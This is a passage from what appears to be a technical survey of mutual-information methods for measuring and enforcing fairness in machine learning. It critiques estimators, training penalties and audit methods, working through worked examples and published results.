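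The first two terms are the adversary's bound, and the last is the average divergence of the true probabilities from the adversary's. Kang and colleagues keep the last term and estimate it with a second model, which learns to distinguish people's real attributes from ones that the adversary generates. This can correct for a weak adversary only if the second model detects what the adversary missed.

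### How a lower bound can fall while dependence remains

A lower bound is useful for proving that dependence exists. Its drawback as a training penalty is that training can reduce the bound without reducing the mutual information. In the earlier example, everyone in group a has the value 0.5, while half of group b has 0.2 and half has 0.8, so the mutual information is 1 bit if the groups are equal in size. An adversary that uses ordinary logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit and the bound is zero. A later user with a better classifier could still recover everyone's group.

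A more flexible adversary, retrained thoroughly each time the representation changes, can tighten the lower bound on mutual information. With a perfect adversary, the bound equals the mutual information, so minimising it is appropriate. Kang and colleagues object that MINE and similar estimators need a well-trained network in every round of training, and that a badly initialised one can give poor estimates and lead training to a bad solution. These are serious practical problems, but they concern the quality of the fitted model, and using an upper bound instead doesn't avoid them.

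CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, is the difference between two averages of a fitted model's log probabilities:

CLUB = E_joint[log q(A|Z)] − E_ind[log q(A|Z)].

If q gives the true probabilities, CLUB equals the mutual information plus the reversed KL divergence, which also cannot be negative. For the 60/40 lender it is 0.058 bits, about twice the mutual information of 0.029 bits. With an imperfect q, the general relationship is

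CLUB = I(Z;A) + D(independence‖q) − D(truth‖q),

where "independence" stands for the overall group shares and "truth" for the actual probabilities of each group given Z, both averaged over the relevant people. CLUB is an upper bound only if q is at least as close to the truth as it is to independence. A model that simply predicts the overall group shares for everyone makes CLUB zero, whatever the true dependence. In the example with representations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a weak q would therefore make both the adversary's lower bound and CLUB's supposed upper bound equal to zero.

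### The FairEnc comparison

FairEnc is a method for training a model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from images and clinical notes. It aims to reduce the model's dependence on race, gender, ethnicity and language. In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) compared CLUB with their own estimator. They rejected MINE and InfoNCE because minimising a lower bound doesn't guarantee a reduction in mutual information, but they did not test either one.

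Its own estimator uses a dictionary of 64 reference vectors learned during training. Each image gets a weight for every vector, larger for nearby ones, and the weights add to 1. Averaging the weights within each group gives a distribution over 64 categories, so the ordinary entropy formula applies. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs, in percent or percentage points. The first two columns average the gaps for the four sensitive attributes. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it.

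| Mutual-information penalty | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.83 ± 6.49 | 73.08 ± 1.22 |
| Dictionary | 5.14 ± 1.24 | 8.72 ± 2.42 | 73.98 ± 3.0 |
| None | 7.02 ± 2.34 | 14.06 ± 2.69 | 74.97 ± 0.8 |

Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is more effective and stable. The averages favour it, but three runs are too few to establish this with such large standard deviations. The results also depend on the weight of the dictionary penalty. Halving that weight raised the parity gap to 10.68 points, worse than with CLUB, and doubling it raised the gap to 6.93. The comparison used settings tuned for FairEnc, which includes the dictionary, so CLUB might have done better with its own settings. All three versions also had adversaries, and CLUB took its fitted model from them.

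The dictionary estimate has the same theoretical weakness that the paper criticises in MINE and InfoNCE. The weights on the 64 vectors depend only on an image's features, so by the data-processing inequality, and apart from sampling error, the estimate is also a lower bound on the mutual information between features and group. If the groups differ in a detail that doesn't affect the weights, the penalty can be zero while the features still reveal group.

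### Networks with countable outputs

Cerrato and colleagues change the network so that its internal representation takes only a limited number of values. In one layer, each neuron outputs either 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depends on the person's features. Because this output is binary, like a yes-or-no loan decision, one can calculate the mutual information between neuron and group exactly from the average probability of a 1 in each group, with no auxiliary model. The result is exact only for the people in the data, since a sample differs from the population.

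They justify their design partly by arguing that the mutual information between an ordinary network's layer and a sensitive attribute is infinite. A layer can have infinite mutual information with a continuous input, but its mutual information with a categorical attribute A never exceeds the entropy H(A). The better argument for their design is that it removes the need for bins, adversaries or a variational bound.

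The calculation handles one neuron at a time, and their first method penalises the sum over all neurons. Their proof that this sum is at least the mutual information of the whole layer assumes that a quantity they call informativeness is never negative, but it can be. Suppose two neurons are each equally likely to output 0 or 1 in both groups, but always agree in group a and always differ in group b. Each neuron alone carries 0 bits about group, so the penalty is zero, yet the pair carries 1 bit if the groups are the same size. The company that hired only younger women and older men showed the same problem.

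Their second method avoids this by counting complete patterns of outputs across the layer. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns and twenty have more than a million, so the table becomes sparse and the estimate is biased again. They suggest drawing the random outputs repeatedly for each person, which reduces the noise from the draws but doesn't add people to the sample.

### Formal limits

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method promises, for any distribution whatever, a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time. With N samples, where N is at least 50, the bound will be no higher than

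2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, even if the true value is far larger. The second term of MINE shows why large values are hard to certify. It averages an exponential, so an extremely rare pair can dominate it, and an event with a probability of 1/N has at least a 25% chance of not appearing in N samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof by Belghazi and colleagues that a moderate number of samples is enough for MINE.

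This limit hardly matters for group fairness. With 1,000 people, the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, while the mutual information is at most 1 bit with two groups and 10 bits with 1,024 groups. The limit could matter for a continuous attribute such as exact income.

A fairness auditor usually has the opposite aim, to show that mutual information is small. For continuous scores, no method can guarantee this without assumptions. Suppose a score has a million possible values and someone randomly assigns each value to one group, so that only members of that group can receive it. The score then reveals everyone's group. But in a sample of 100 people, there is a 99.5% chance that no two have the same score, in which case the data look exactly like data from a fair score. The auditor has to assume that people with nearly equal scores have similar probabilities of belonging to each group. This is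 reasonable for most credit scores but less so for a representation that a company designed to pass an audit.

Guarantees exist for quantities with a known, finite number of values. Stefani and colleagues start by bounding the total absolute difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities. To keep this difference at or below 0.1 with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 1,100 records for a two-by-two table and about 28,000 for a table with two groups and 100 score bins.

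Separation and sufficiency are also hard to test when the quantity they condition on is continuous. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) study tests of whether two quantities are independent given a continuous third one. They prove that if a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence, its chance of detecting any given violation is also at most 5%. Such a test is no better at detecting violations than ignoring the data and reporting one at random 5% of the time.

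Estimation is difficult for continuous quantities because no two people have exactly the same value. Suppose repayment depends only on the credit score, so sufficiency holds. Among people with scores between 600 and 650, members of one group may still have higher scores on average and therefore repay more often. A test that treats everyone in this range as having the same score could report a violation that doesn't exist. Narrower ranges reduce the problem but contain fewer people, and without further assumptions the auditor can't know when they are narrow enough.

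The theorem applies even if group and repayment are both binary, because it depends on whether the quantity held fixed is continuous. Sufficiency holds the score fixed, so an auditor can't test it for a continuous score without assumptions. Separation holds the outcome fixed, so an auditor can test it separately among repayers and non-repayers, but can't test it without assumptions when the outcome is continuous, such as income or the size of an insurance claim. Independence holds nothing fixed, so a permutation test of it is valid even for continuous scores.

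Shah and Peters propose a test with weaker assumptions. For sufficiency, an auditor predicts group from the score, predicts repayment from the score, and tests whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is valid if both predictions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors, measured against the best possible predictions, must shrink faster than 1/n. The test can miss some violations, for instance if one group repays more often than the other at low scores and less often at high scores, so that the two correlations cancel.

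### What simulations can test

Simulating data with known mutual information can reveal dependence that an estimator misses. For example, logistic regression on the test scores with equal averages would give an estimate near zero instead of the true 0.134 bits, which would show the need for a better classifier. Repeating the simulation with different sample sizes would show how many people that classifier needs for an accurate estimate.

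An auditor can make such tests more realistic by using the actual scores. Shuffling the group labels makes the true mutual information zero, so a consistently positive estimate must be an error of the method. The auditor can also assign labels with known probabilities at each score, which creates a known amount of dependence. If the method recovers that amount, the auditor has some reason to trust a low estimate for the real labels.

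That reason is weaker if the real dependence has a different form from the simulated one. The problem is most serious for representations trained under a fairness penalty, because the training removes whatever dependence the penalty's estimator can detect and may leave the rest. The same estimator will then give a low estimate whether or not the representation is fair. A more demanding test is to train several new classifiers, of different kinds from the one in the penalty, and see whether any can predict group from the finished representation.

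## Experiments that train models with a mutual-information penalty

Researchers also use estimates of mutual information as a penalty during training, so that a model learns to predict accurately while its predictions depend less on group. In most experiments, the penalty lowers the dependence it measures, but it does not always make decisions more equal across groups. This is because most of these penalties measure how much predicted probabilities depend on group, whereas a lender, for example, decides by applying a cut-off to those probabilities.

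### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its prediction loss, usually the average log loss. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

prediction loss + η · Î(Ŷ;A).

The weight η controls the trade-off between accuracy and dependence. When η is zero, training does not account for fairness. Larger values reduce dependence further but also lower accuracy more.

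Training proceeds in small steps, and each step requires the slope of the objective, meaning how much it changes when a parameter changes slightly. An estimate from counts of decisions has no useful slope. With a cut-off of 0.5, raising an applicant's probability from 0.62 to 0.63 changes no decision and therefore no count. The usual solution is to average the probabilities themselves:

P̂(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = average predicted probability in group a.

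These "soft" rates change smoothly with the parameters, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. If two groups of equal size have average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.020 nats, the same as for the lender with those approval rates.

Experiments often need large weights because the penalty's slope is small compared with that of the log loss. In this example, raising the probability of one member of group a increases the penalty at a rate of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, divided by the number of people. If that person repaid and has a probability of 0.6, the same change lowers the log loss at a rate of 1/0.6 = 1.67, divided by the same number. The penalty needs a weight of about 4 to offset this. Once the group averages are 0.51 and 0.49, the 0.405 falls to 0.04 and the penalty needs a weight of about 42, so the last part of a gap is the hardest to remove.

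The soft estimate is exact for a lender who approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability, but it can be badly wrong for one who uses a cut-off. For a yes-or-no prediction, the estimate is zero whenever the groups have the same average probability, which is only the weak form of demographic parity. With the earlier scores of 0.5 in group a and 0.2 or 0.8 in group b, the penalty is zero even though each person's group can be determined from their score.

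### The prejudice remover

Kamishima and colleagues' 2012 method, the prejudice remover, adds the soft penalty and a standard penalty on large weights to logistic regression. They tested it on 16,281 Adult records with 13 features besides sex, using five-fold cross-validation.

The model has separate weights for men and women, so it needs each person's sex as an input, and a man and a woman with otherwise identical features can get different predictions. By the paper's definition, this is direct prejudice, which the penalty does not target.

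The table includes a rival method by Calders and Verwer. It trains a separate naive Bayes model for each sex, then adjusts the models' overall rates step by step until the gap in the predicted classes disappears.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Normalised prejudice index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.189 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
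| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Calders and Verwer | 0.813 | −0.002 | 0.000004 |

At η = 30, the parity gap had fallen by 95%, but the normalised index (mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two entropies) had fallen by only two thirds. This is probably because the model had almost stopped predicting high incomes. Its accuracy was 76.9%, and predicting a low income for everyone would give about 76%. If it predicted a high income for 1% of men and no women, the gap would be 0.010 and the index 0.017, which matches the table. Mutual information would then be only 0.004 bits, but every favourable prediction would go to a man. The index is therefore a better warning here than the parity gap, which is misleadingly small.

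The rival method was both more accurate and much closer to independence than the prejudice remover at η = 15 or 30. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes prejudice less efficiently, but argue that it distinguishes between features, whereas the rival method raises the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group equally.

Kamishima and colleagues ran a simulation with 20,000 records and two features. The first feature was random noise, and the second was the same noise plus 1 in one group and minus 1 in the other, so it revealed group membership. Without a penalty, both features had weights of about 11. With η = 150, the weights were about 55 and −53. Kamishima and colleagues note that the second weight is slightly smaller in magnitude and conclude that their method pushes the model toward ignoring features that depend on the sensitive attribute.

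The weights do not support the conclusion that the model ignored the second feature, because that feature's weight would then be near zero. The model roughly subtracts one feature from the other, then adds a different constant for each group, −53.6 or 53.6, which cancels the shift. What remains depends on the noise in nearly the same way in both groups. The model therefore removed the dependence by using group membership.

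The objective can also have many local minima, solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. In the simulation, results became unstable when η was above 200.

### Equal probabilities and unequal decisions

In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (2017), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues investigated why the rival method had done so much better. They distinguished two kinds of independence. Model-based independence holds if decisions drawn at random from the model's probabilities would be independent of group. Actual independence holds if the decisions made by applying a cut-off to those probabilities are independent of group.

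An example with their numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose 40% of each group repay, and the lender knows only whether an applicant owns a home. In group a, which makes up 90% of applicants, 40% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers own a home. In group b, the figures are 50% and 20%.

| | Share of group | Chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, homeowners | 34% | 47% |
| Group a, others | 66% | 36% |
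| Group b, homeowners | 32% | 63% |
| Group b, others | 68% | 29% |

The average probability is 40% in both groups, so the soft penalty is zero. But with a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves 32% of group b and nobody in group a. The decisions carry 0.114 bits of information about group, almost a quarter of H(A), which is 0.469 bits.

Kamishima and colleagues then computed the penalty from the decisions themselves. This version has no usable gradient, so they minimised it with Powell's method, which only compares values of the objective. They tested both penalties on 15,696 Adult records and on 60,420 Dutch census records, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-income occupation. The models without a penalty did not use sex as an input.

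| Data and penalty | Accuracy | Predicted high | Parity gap | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 0.862 | 18.5% | 0.172 | 0.045 |
| Adult, on probabilities | 0.814 | 5.0% | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Adult, on decisions | 0.828 | 24.1% | 0.008 | 0.00007 |
| Dutch, none | 0.819 | 42.2% | 0.171 | 0.022 |
| Dutch, on probabilities | 0.790 | 32.0% | 0.161 | 0.023 |
| Dutch, on decisions | 0.716 | 63.5% | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

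On the Dutch data, the penalty on probabilities lowered accuracy by three percentage points and barely changed the gap. On the Adult data, it reduced the gap, but largely by making high predictions rare. Assuming a third of the people were women, their rate of high predictions was 0.29 times men's without a penalty and 0.18 times men's with it, so the penalty made the predictions less fair by the four-fifths rule.

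The penalty on decisions made them nearly independent of sex in both data sets, but greatly reduced accuracy on the Dutch data. Kamishima and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, training ordinary logistic regressions and then choosing a separate cut-off for each sex. This brought the gap to 0.001 or less in both data sets, with accuracies of 0.840 and 0.778. For a lender that wants equal approval rates and is allowed to use group membership in its decisions, these results favour separate cut-offs over a training penalty.

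### From one attribute to several

Later work extended the penalty to other criteria and estimators. *Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2018), by Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash, presents one of several methods that apply information theory to conditional criteria. In 2020, Cho, Hwang and Suh published a mutual-information method that covers both independence and separation. *FR-Train* (2020) uses a discriminator, a second model that predicts a person's group from the first model's prediction, and includes a proof that the best possible discriminator gives exactly the mutual information. A real discriminator may fall short of the best one and give only a lower bound, and Elhabebe and colleagues warn that reducing such a bound might not reduce the mutual information.

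*MIFair*, from April 2026, again uses averaged probabilities. Its template replaces the decision Ŷ in I(Ŷ;A) with whatever variable a fairness criterion requires to be independent of the group A.

| Criterion | What should be independent of group |
|---|---|
| Independence | The decision |
| Equal opportunity | The decision, among people with a favourable outcome |
| Predictive equality | The decision, among people with an unfavourable outcome |
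| Separation | Both of the previous two, each with a chosen weight |
| Overall accuracy equality | Whether the decision matches the outcome |

The list leaves out sufficiency. Kang and colleagues had already minimised mutual information with several attributes at once in 2021, although the paper presents its multi-attribute experiments as new.

The main experiment divided 45,222 Adult records into eight groups by sex, race (white or not) and relationship status (in a family or not). The smallest group made up 2% of the data. Each training step for the small neural network used all 33,916 training records, so that every group was present.

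Eight groups have 28 pairwise gaps. A penalty weight of about 0.16 was enough to bring every parity gap within 0.2, but equal opportunity required a weight of about 13. A tolerance of 0.2 is loose for this task, because a model that predicted high incomes for 20% of one group and none of another would meet it.

Equal opportunity was harder to achieve because only about a quarter of the people have high incomes. Even if that proportion held in the smallest group, the training data would include only about 170 high-income people from it. The penalty worked least well for the non-white groups, whose estimated rates were least reliable.

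Before any penalty was applied, the mutual information between predicted income and the eight groups was 0.0037. The mutual information between recorded income and sex alone is 0.024 nats, and adding race and relationship status can only increase it. The low value for predicted income may be due to the network's strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, which keeps predicted probabilities close to the average. A soft estimate can therefore be low because a model gives everyone a similar probability.

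The paper also concludes that the network was initially less biased on overall accuracy than on independence, because the starting value was 0.0019 for overall accuracy and 0.0037 for independence. This conflicts with a footnote in the paper, which says that raw values for different criteria are not directly comparable.

A second set of experiments used CelebA, a collection of 202,600 photographs of celebrities. The model classified hair as blond, brown or black, and the people were divided into four groups by sex and by whether they were labelled chubby in the data. The strongest penalty reduced mutual information by 96% and lowered accuracy by at most 9.1%. The parity gap has no single natural form for three classes, so this result supports the use of mutual information better than the Adult results do.

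Training for the wrong fairness criterion can do harm. When the network was trained for equal overall accuracy on the Adult data, the gaps in accuracy shrank towards zero, but the parity gaps improved only slightly and equal opportunity got substantially worse. A lender can likewise be equally accurate for two groups but approve them at different rates, if it makes different kinds of mistakes in each. Suppose each group has 50 repayers and 50 non-repayers. In group a the lender approves all the repayers and 20 of the others, and in group b it approves 30 repayers and nobody else. Its decisions are correct for 80% of each group, yet it approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b.

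### A comparison with impossible entries

*MIFair* compares its penalty with the method in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Cho, Hwang and Suh, 2020). That method replaces the jump at the cut-off with a smooth approximation, so that training can use the rates of actual decisions. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference where that paper appeared, called this the method's key benefit and noted that the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes (NeurIPS, 2020).

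The comparison used 20 groups defined by sex and race in the Adult data. "Deviation" is the difference between each group's rate of high predictions and the overall rate, summed over all groups. The first column gives the penalty's weight as a fraction of its maximum.

| Weight | Accuracy: *MIFair* | Accuracy: rival | Deviation: *MIFair* | Deviation: rival | Mutual information: *MIFair* | Mutual information: rival |
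|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 76.0% | 0.610 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% | 67.6% | 0.541 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 60.2% | 0.191 | 0.081 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |

In every row with a penalty, the rival has a lower deviation but a higher mutual information. The paper concludes from this that the two measures capture bias differently. Unlike mutual information, the deviation does count a tiny group as much as a large one, but that cannot explain the second row. For yes-or-no decisions, mutual information in nats is never larger than χ², and χ² is never larger than the total deviation. Decisions with a deviation of 0.021 therefore have at most 0.021 nats of mutual information, so the second row's value of 0.32 is impossible.

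The paper does not specify whether each column describes decisions or probabilities. If some columns describe decisions and others describe probabilities, the figures could be consistent, but only in an extreme case. When groups have nearly equal decision rates at a cut-off of 0.5, their average probabilities can differ by at most about 0.5, which limits the soft mutual information to about 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. To reach that limit, the model would have to assign probabilities just under 0.5 to groups that together contain 40% of the people, and zero to everyone else.

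A misprint is more likely, since 0.032 would fit between the neighbouring values of 0.0283 and 0.035. Even 0.032 would be slightly too high for decisions with a deviation of 0.021, so the mutual-information column would have to describe probabilities instead.

The rival's low accuracy is a bigger problem for the comparison. About 75% of the people have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate, with zero deviation and zero mutual information. The rival does little better than this in the second row and worse in the last two. Nobody would use such strong penalty settings, and the table has no row where the two methods have similar accuracy under a penalty, so it doesn't show which method removes more dependence at a given accuracy.

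### Xu's penalty for separation

Xu applies the soft estimate to I(Ŷ;A|Y). At each training step, the method takes a batch of people and averages the predicted probabilities for each group within each recorded outcome. It then uses KL divergence to measure how far each group's average distribution is from the average for everyone with the same outcome, and averages these divergences, weighted by group size.

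The prediction loss and the penalty can have slopes of very different sizes, so Xu divides each by the size of its own slope before combining them:

(1 − λ) · scaled prediction loss + λ · scaled penalty.

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. In a test without this scaling, the models covered a much narrower range of trade-offs and never became as useful.

| Data | People | Prediction | Sensitive attribute |
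|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | High income | Sex |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | Reoffending within two years | Race, Black or white |
| Bank | 45,211 | Whether a client opens a term deposit | Marital status, two categories |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Smiling | Sex |
| American Community Survey | 2,576 | Occupation, 20 classes | Race, nine groups |

The comparison methods included adversarial training, weighting groups with high losses more heavily, and versions of *FR-Train* and Kang and colleagues' InfoFair. InfoFair mainly targets independence, and Xu adapted it, so its results here are little evidence of how well the original achieves that goal. All the neural methods used the same network design and five-fold cross-validation.

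Predictions lost information most steeply on the Bank data as the violation of separation approached zero. Until the violation was very small, they stayed almost as informative as without a penalty. A summary table gives the best results under limits on the equalized-odds gap, which averages the groups' differences in false positive and false negative rates. With a limit of 0.02, Xu's method had an accuracy of 86.5% and an AUC of 0.914. With a limit of 0.01, these fell to 83.0% and 0.880. The accuracies are calculated as if the model drew each decision at random from its probabilities.

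On the Bank data, no adversarially trained model within the 0.01 limit had an AUC above 0.518, barely better than guessing. Accuracy alone would still have favoured adversarial training, which reached 88.1% with a gap of only 0.0006. A model that predicts "no deposit" for almost everyone would give such results, because few clients open a deposit.

On the Adult data, a network that didn't receive sex as an input had an equalized-odds gap of 0.012, an accuracy of 71.3% and an AUC of 0.793. With the gap limited to 0.02, the penalised network had a similar AUC (0.794) but a lower accuracy (69.6%). The penalty was useful only under the stricter limit of 0.01, which the network without sex as an input did not meet.

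The occupation task tests the method's main advantage, that it needs no changes for 20 outcomes and nine groups. With a violation of at most 0.005, the method and *FR-Train* both predicted 8.7% of occupations correctly, compared with 8.2% for InfoFair and 5% for random guesses. The differences between the three methods are too small to show which is best. The violations are also uncertain, because a test fold has fewer than three people per combination of occupation and group.

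### Violations that a cut-off hides

In the homeowners example, a cut-off created dependence that the average probabilities did not show. On CelebA, Xu found that a cut-off reduced dependence. When decisions were drawn at random, adversarial training, *FR-Train* and a method called Fair Dummy all had equalized-odds gaps above 0.05 in the summary table. After a cut-off, all three had gaps below 0.01. The probabilities still differed by sex among people with the same expression, but the final classes hardly did.

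*FR-Train* had a gap of 0.002 and an AUC of 0.921, but its decisions were only 52.6% accurate. About half the photographs show a smile, so this accuracy is close to chance, and the cut-off must have been very poor. The model was never good on both measures at once, because the AUC describes its probabilities and the gap describes its decisions.

Xu's own method had the reverse problem. With random draws, it reached a gap of 0.020 with 71.0% accuracy, but with a cut-off, the only version with a gap below 0.02 was no better than guessing. Part of the difference may arise because Xu chose the cut-offs by maximising accuracy minus λ times the equalized-odds gap. If this λ is each method's own penalty weight, it was at most 1 for Xu's method and 100 million for the *FR-Train* model above, which would make accuracy almost irrelevant to the choice of that model's cut-off.

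Whether hidden dependence matters depends on which of the model's outputs people use. If a bank uses one fixed cut-off and discards the probabilities, only the decisions affect applicants. If it also uses the probabilities to set interest rates, or later changes the cut-off, the dependence can reappear. Developers should measure dependence in every output that people will use.

### Benchmarks and deployed decisions

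These experiments can show that a penalty reduces dependence among people who weren't in the training data, and how much it lowers accuracy on the same records. The evidence is somewhat optimistic, because Xu's summary table reports results for the penalty weight that did best on the test folds under each limit, while a lender has to choose a weight before seeing how it performs on new applicants.

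A ranking of methods on one data set may not hold on another. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) describe a "portability trap", in which a method that suits one setting does not suit another. They argue that no general leaderboard is possible because definitions of bias depend so heavily on context. They also observe that researchers often compare new methods with only a few older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and that methods designed for yes-or-no decisions do worse when judged on scores.

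Benchmarks also measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be unfair. In their 2017 paper, Kamishima and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, giving each a fair label that was independent of group and a recorded label that was biased. They trained the models only on the recorded labels, and the averages below come from 100 repetitions.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on fair labels |
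|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.984 | 0.894 |
| Penalty on probabilities | 0.928 | 0.920 |
| Penalty on decisions | 0.924 | 0.906 |
| Calders and Verwer | 0.908 | 0.932 |

Every fairness method lowers accuracy in the first column and raises it in the second, but an ordinary benchmark would show only the first. The simulation favours these methods because it assumes that the fair labels are independent of group. If the groups really differed, forcing equal rates could also lower accuracy on the true outcomes. Real data sets don't include the fair labels needed to compute the second column, so a lender cannot tell from a benchmark which case applies.

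Deployment differs from these experiments in other ways. Loan officers may override the model, applicants may differ from the people in the training data, and a bank that is not allowed to use sex in its decisions cannot use a model with separate weights for men and women. None of these data sets records what happened after someone used a penalised model to make decisions about real people.

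## Audits of recorded data and existing decisions

An auditor takes existing decisions as given, whereas a model's developer can adjust the model to reduce a penalty. The auditor uses the records to study the process behind the decisions, which may be a model, a committee, or the whole chain of events that led to a recorded outcome.

### Fairness of a model and fairness of the data

Rudoler and colleagues distinguish model fairness, a property of one fitted model, from data fairness, a property of the process that generates the data. Their example is a university that wants to know whether its admissions are unfair to some group. The university has no formula to examine, so it looks at the relationship between application materials and outcomes. An unfair relationship can affect any model later trained on the records.

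The parity gap in the data can be defined as the difference between the groups' average values of D(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the true probability of the outcome for people with features x. A fitted model only approximates D, so its gap can differ from the gap in the data. In one simulation with no disparity in the population, models trained on small samples could learn a spurious disparity. A larger evaluation sample could then make inferences about the population worse, because it narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

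Targeted learning is a statistical method that corrects for such errors. To estimate the parity gap, an auditor fits two models on part of the data, one for the outcome and one for group membership. The auditor then measures the outcome model's errors on the remaining records and uses a weighted average of them to correct the estimate. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it nearly vanishes if either model is right. In a simulation where both models had the wrong form, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap only 72% of the time, even with 10,000 training records.

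### A targeted estimate of conditional mutual information

Rudoler and colleagues estimate I(Y;A|X) to measure the dependence between group and outcome that remains among people with the same features. They fit a model p(a,y|x) that gives each person a probability for each of the four combinations of group and outcome. A simple estimate is the average, over new records, of the log ratio of the joint probability to the product of the marginal probabilities given x, but it can be negative if the model fits badly.

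The targeted version adjusts the fitted probabilities before calculating anything. Apart from a constant that makes the four probabilities add up to 1, the adjustment is

p(a,y|x) × [ p(a,y|x) / (p(a|x) p(y|x)) ]^ε.

A positive ε strengthens the fitted dependence and a negative one weakens it. At ε = −1 the dependence disappears. The method chooses a value that makes the new records more probable, updates the probabilities and repeats. It stops when the average log ratio in the records matches the average that the adjusted probabilities p* predict. The estimate is then

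Î(Y;A|X) = (1/n) Σᵢ D( p*(a,y|xᵢ) ‖ p*(a|xᵢ) p*(y|xᵢ) ).

Each term is a KL divergence, so the estimate cannot be negative. A person with adjusted probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the same values as in the table for the 60/40 lender, contributes 0.020 nats.

Rudoler and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 30 features. Five influenced both group and outcome, eight influenced only the outcome, and 17 were noise. Group and outcome were dependent overall but independent given the five shared features, so the true conditional mutual information was zero when the auditor included all five. The table shows the results for that case from 200 data sets of 5,000 records each, assuming natural logarithms.

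| Estimate | Average | 95% intervals containing zero | False alarms (5% intended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.0186 nats (−0.027 bits) | 3% | 0% |
| Targeted | 0.0006 nats (0.0008 bits) | 97% | 9% |

The targeted estimate is clearly better here, but its good coverage may not carry over to other data because the usual standard error formula fails at independence. The simulation also shows that good predictors of the outcome are not enough. The eight features that influenced only the outcome were always included, but they could not remove the dependence caused by a missing shared feature.

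### An 18-point gap with almost no conditional dependence

Rudoler and colleagues then analysed a 49,531-record reconstruction of the Adult data and the records of 20,798 US law students. They used 60% of each data set for fitting and the rest for evaluation. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Data and outcome | Groups | Parity gap | I(Y;A\|X), nats | I(Y;A\|X), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
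| Adult, income above $50,000 | Men and women | 0.180 (0.170 to 0.191) | 0.0008 (0.0003 to 0.0014) | 0.0012 |
| Law School, passing the bar exam | White and non-white | 0.192 (0.172 to 0.212) | 0.0001 (−0.0002 to 0.0005) | 0.0001 |

The fitted models' own parity gaps were almost the same, at 0.178 and 0.194. The model and the data differed more on equal opportunity in Adult, where the gap was 0.101 for the model and an estimated 0.072 for the data, although the intervals overlap.

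Conditioning on the features removes about 97% of the 0.024 nats of mutual information between income and sex in the Adult dataset. The gap of 18 percentage points between the sexes remains because the features reflect the group difference, just as a gap remains when a lender deletes the sensitive attribute.

The Adult result does not show that employers pay men and women alike, because the features include the "relationship" column, which leaves hardly any women to compare with the people listed as husbands. In general, I(Y;A|X) cannot exceed H(A|X), the uncertainty about group that remains once the features are known. Adding a copy of A to the features would therefore always make I(Y;A|X) zero, however unequal the outcomes.

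The Law School result is more informative because the dataset's features, such as admission test scores, grades and family income, do not reveal race so directly. The result suggests that white and non-white students with similar records pass the bar at similar rates, but it doesn't explain why the two groups' records differ. Neither result audits a particular decision-maker, since the outcomes are incomes and exam results.

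### Which differences count as legitimate

Choosing what to condition on means deciding which group differences may justify different outcomes. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the errors that come from conditioning on too little or too much. A fair bank can look discriminatory if it considers payment history and the auditor has no record of it. Controlling for something that has no proper bearing on the decision can hide discrimination.

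The US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) resembles the earlier example of an employer who demands an unneeded degree. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with the same education would have hidden the disparity. Similarly, an audit of redlining that compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

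Jung and colleagues propose estimating each person's risk from all the available information and then controlling for that risk alone. In 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, they found that police searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. These disparities were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that controlled for every recorded variable. The approach is persuasive when the decision has one clear purpose, such as finding weapons, but it requires a reliable record of whether the decision achieved that purpose.

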